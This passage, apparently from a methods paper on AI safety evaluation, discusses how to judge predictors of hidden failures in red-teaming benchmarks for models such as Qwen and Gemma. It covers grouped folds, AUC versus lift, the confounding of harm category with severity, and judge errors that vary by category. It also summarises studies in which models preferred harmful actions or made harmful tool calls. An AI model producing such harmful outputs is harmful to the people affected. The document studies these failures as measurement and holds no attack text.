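For Qwen, the full model found twice as many hidden failures as the metadata model did, a gap far too large to be chance. The full model's ranking therefore uses information that the metadata model could not get from the labels. For Gemma, the difference is 12 failures, which could easily be noise.

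However, prompts with the same intent always shared a fold, so the metadata model was never trained on outcomes from the intent it was ranking and had to rely on broader labels. The benchmark has 314 intents, with about 18 prompts each. A table of failure rates for each intent would probably have done better.

This handicap affects the embeddings less, because they can show that an unfamiliar intent resembles a risky one from the training data. Ranking Qwen's prompts only by their similarity to the five nearest known failures gave a lift of 2.40. The full model may therefore give high scores to all 18 prompts of a risky-looking intent without being able to tell which of them will fail. The AUC within intents would show whether it can. Computing it would require no new responses, since the researchers already have a score and an outcome for every prompt. Each intent also lies in a single fold,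 so the reversed ranking from pooled folds could not occur.

The paper reports lift and recall but no AUC values. This makes its two models hard to compare, because the maximum lift, unlike the maximum AUC, depends on the failure rate. If every prompt in Qwen's top tenth had failed, the lift would have been 6.2. Gemma had so few hidden failures that a perfect ranking would have reached a lift of 10.

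### What harm categories add to severity

Jaipersaud and Creager ran the nested comparison in the opposite direction, testing what harm categories add to two features. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms and measured the model's preference for the harmful action over refusal as the difference between its scores for the two answers. They estimated the two features, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, from separate questions about which of two losses or two harms was worse. The features together explained 55.8% of the variance in held-out combinations. Adding an offset for each of the six harm categories, such as deception or coercion, raised this to 59.0%.

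The small gain suggests that the type of harm matters little once a model includes severity. But the design made their effects easy to separate, because each category contained one mild, one intermediate and one severe harm. In a benchmark where the fraud prompts are mild and the weapons prompts severe, category and severity would overlap, and adding either to a model that already included the other would seem to improve its predictions little. Benchmark authors could use the same balanced design to weaken the confound before anyone fits a model.

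Jaipersaud and Creager don't give a result for categories alone, so their figures don't show what severity adds to category. Their outcome is also preference strength on a continuous scale, not a record of failures. A separate test in the same paper does use a yes-or-no outcome, whether the model makes a harmful tool call. The researchers inserted either the harmful or the refusing answer into the transcript and let the model act. Using the inserted answer and details of the prompt's layout as predictors lowered the held-out log loss by 0.592. Adding the harm category, the type of goal and the strength of preference lowered it by only another 0.013, because the inserted answer is so closely tied to the outcome that it leaves little for any category to add.

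None of the safety studies discussed here reports category-only, feature-only and combined AUCs with harm category as the control.

### Judge errors that differ by category

All of these comparisons take the failure labels as given, but a judge whose error rates differ between categories can create a confound even when the true failure rates are equal. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts in each of two equally large categories, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses in one category and 30% in the other. The measured failure rates are then 14.5% and 37%. The category-only AUC is 0.65, when it would be 0.5 with correct labels, and any category proxy will seem to predict failures.

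Judge errors can also make an increment look smaller than it is. In the two-category example, suppose the judge labels everything in A correctly, but misses 20% of the failures in B and wrongly flags 20% of the successes there. That is 50 errors of each kind, so B still has 250 labelled failures. Its base rate and the category-only AUC stay the same, so checking base rates alone would not reveal the errors. But the fine-grained feature now fires on 130 of the 250 labelled failures in B instead of 150, and on 70 of the 250 labelled successes instead of 50. Its AUC within B falls from 0.70 to 0.62, and the AUC increment falls from 0.081 to 0.057.

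The judge's errors can create an increment only if they are related to the feature within a category. Suppose half of the responses in B quote the user's request, whether they are harmful or not, and none in A do. A feature that detects these quotations doesn't help distinguish harmful from safe responses within either category. But if the judge wrongly flags 40% of the safe responses that contain a quotation, those errors add 50 false failures to B.

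| Responses in B | Labelled failures | Labelled successes | Labelled failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a quotation | 175 | 75 | 70% |
| Without a quotation | 125 | 125 | 50% |

The category-only AUC is now 0.775 and the combined AUC is 0.802, so a feature that predicts only the judge's mistakes has an increment of 0.027. Cross-validation can't reveal the problem, because the held-out labels contain the same kind of mistakes. If the judge's errors depended only on whether a response was in A or B, the feature's increment would still be zero. The risk is therefore greatest when the baseline uses one grouping, such as harm type, and the judge's errors follow another, such as attack template.

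Repeated sampling magnifies a judge's small error rate. Broadwater and Broadwater count a prompt as a hidden failure if the judge flags at least one of 150 responses. Suppose a prompt never produces a real failure and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 13.9%, which is close to Qwen's overall hidden-failure rate of 16.0%. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance is 1.5%. Two equally safe categories could therefore differ almost tenfold in their measured rate of hidden failures if the judge's error rate differed between them. Requiring two flagged responses would cut the 13.9% to about 1%, but it would also miss some real but very rare failures.

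The Gemma results limit how common the judge's false alarms could be. Only 3.8% of Gemma's clean prompts became hidden failures, so if false alarms were independent and equally likely for all clean prompts, their rate must have been below about 3 in 10,000. The rate of false alarms in each category, or on Qwen's responses, is unknown. In the hand-scored sample, the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered safe, but that sample had a far higher proportion of flagged responses than the full data. The researchers also note that the sample is too small to estimate the judge's accuracy in individual categories.

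The best check is to hand-label responses from every combination of category and feature value, without showing the annotator the judge's verdict or the feature. With 50 safe responses in each group, the standard error of a 40% false-alarm rate is about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the quotation problem, but detecting smaller differences requires larger samples.

Analysts should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for each category, because the usual agreement coefficients also depend on how common failures are. In one of the Broadwaters' comparisons, two automated judging methods agreed on 98.8% of responses, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.387 because failures were very rare. In another, agreement was lower at 95.8% but kappa was higher at 0.634. A low kappa in a category with few failures therefore doesn't prove that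 the judge is worse there. Similarly, Van Doren and Ford found much lower agreement between raters for Claude Sonnet 3.5 than for GPT-4o, and attribute this mainly to Claude's many refusals.

Human labels don't remove the problem entirely. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. If two people label the same sample, the analyst can repeat the comparison with each set of labels and treat an increment that appears with only one set as weak evidence.

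### What to report

Barrios and Barrios propose a Benchmark Card for safety benchmarks, a short list of measurements such as how well one can guess the labels without seeing the image. A similar table for an error predictor would let readers check for most of the problems described so far. The right-hand column shows the entries for the fine-grained feature in the two-category example.

| Item | What to report | Fine-grained feature |
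|---|---|---|
| Error | The event that counts as a failure, and how unresolved runs count | Not available, because the example only says that the model "fails" |
| Failures per category | Failures and total prompts in each category | A: 50 of 500; B: 250 of 500 |
| Origin of the labels | Judge or human, with miss and false-alarm rates by category | Not available, because the example assumes correct labels |
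| Fold rule | What stays together in one fold, and where tuning takes place | Not available, because the example fits and ranks the same prompts |
| Three AUCs | Category-only, feature-only and combined, on held-out data | 0.738, 0.700 and 0.819, not held out |
| AUC increment | Estimate and 95% interval | 0.081, about 0.066 to 0.096 |
| Within-category AUC | Average, its weights and the value for each category | 0.70 in A, in B and on average (about 0.67 to 0.73) |
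| Same-category share (w) | Share of failure-success pairs from one category | 0.405 |
| Unseen categories | Result when training leaves out a category | 0.70 in A and in B, but only because the example gives the feature the same firing rates in both |

The intervals treat the prompts as independent and the fitted ranking as fixed. In a real evaluation, the analyst would use the grouped bootstrap described earlier. The table should also list every set of categories the analyst tried.

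Suppose a real evaluation produced these numbers on held-out data, with labels that people had checked in both categories. It could then support three conclusions:

1. On this benchmark, adding the feature to the labels A and B improved the ranking of failures, from an AUC of 0.738 to 0.819.
2. The feature ranked failures above successes more often than chance within both A and B, so it could help a tester decide which prompts to review first in either category.
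3. The feature worked in each of these two categories when the training data came from the other, but two categories are too few to predict how it would do in a third.

The first conclusion includes the labels because how much the feature adds depends on how the prompts are grouped. The second is a recommendation to use the feature for ordering a review, without a claim that it detects failures. In A, 30 of the 120 prompts on which the feature fires are failures, so a developer who blocked all 120 would block three successes for each failure.
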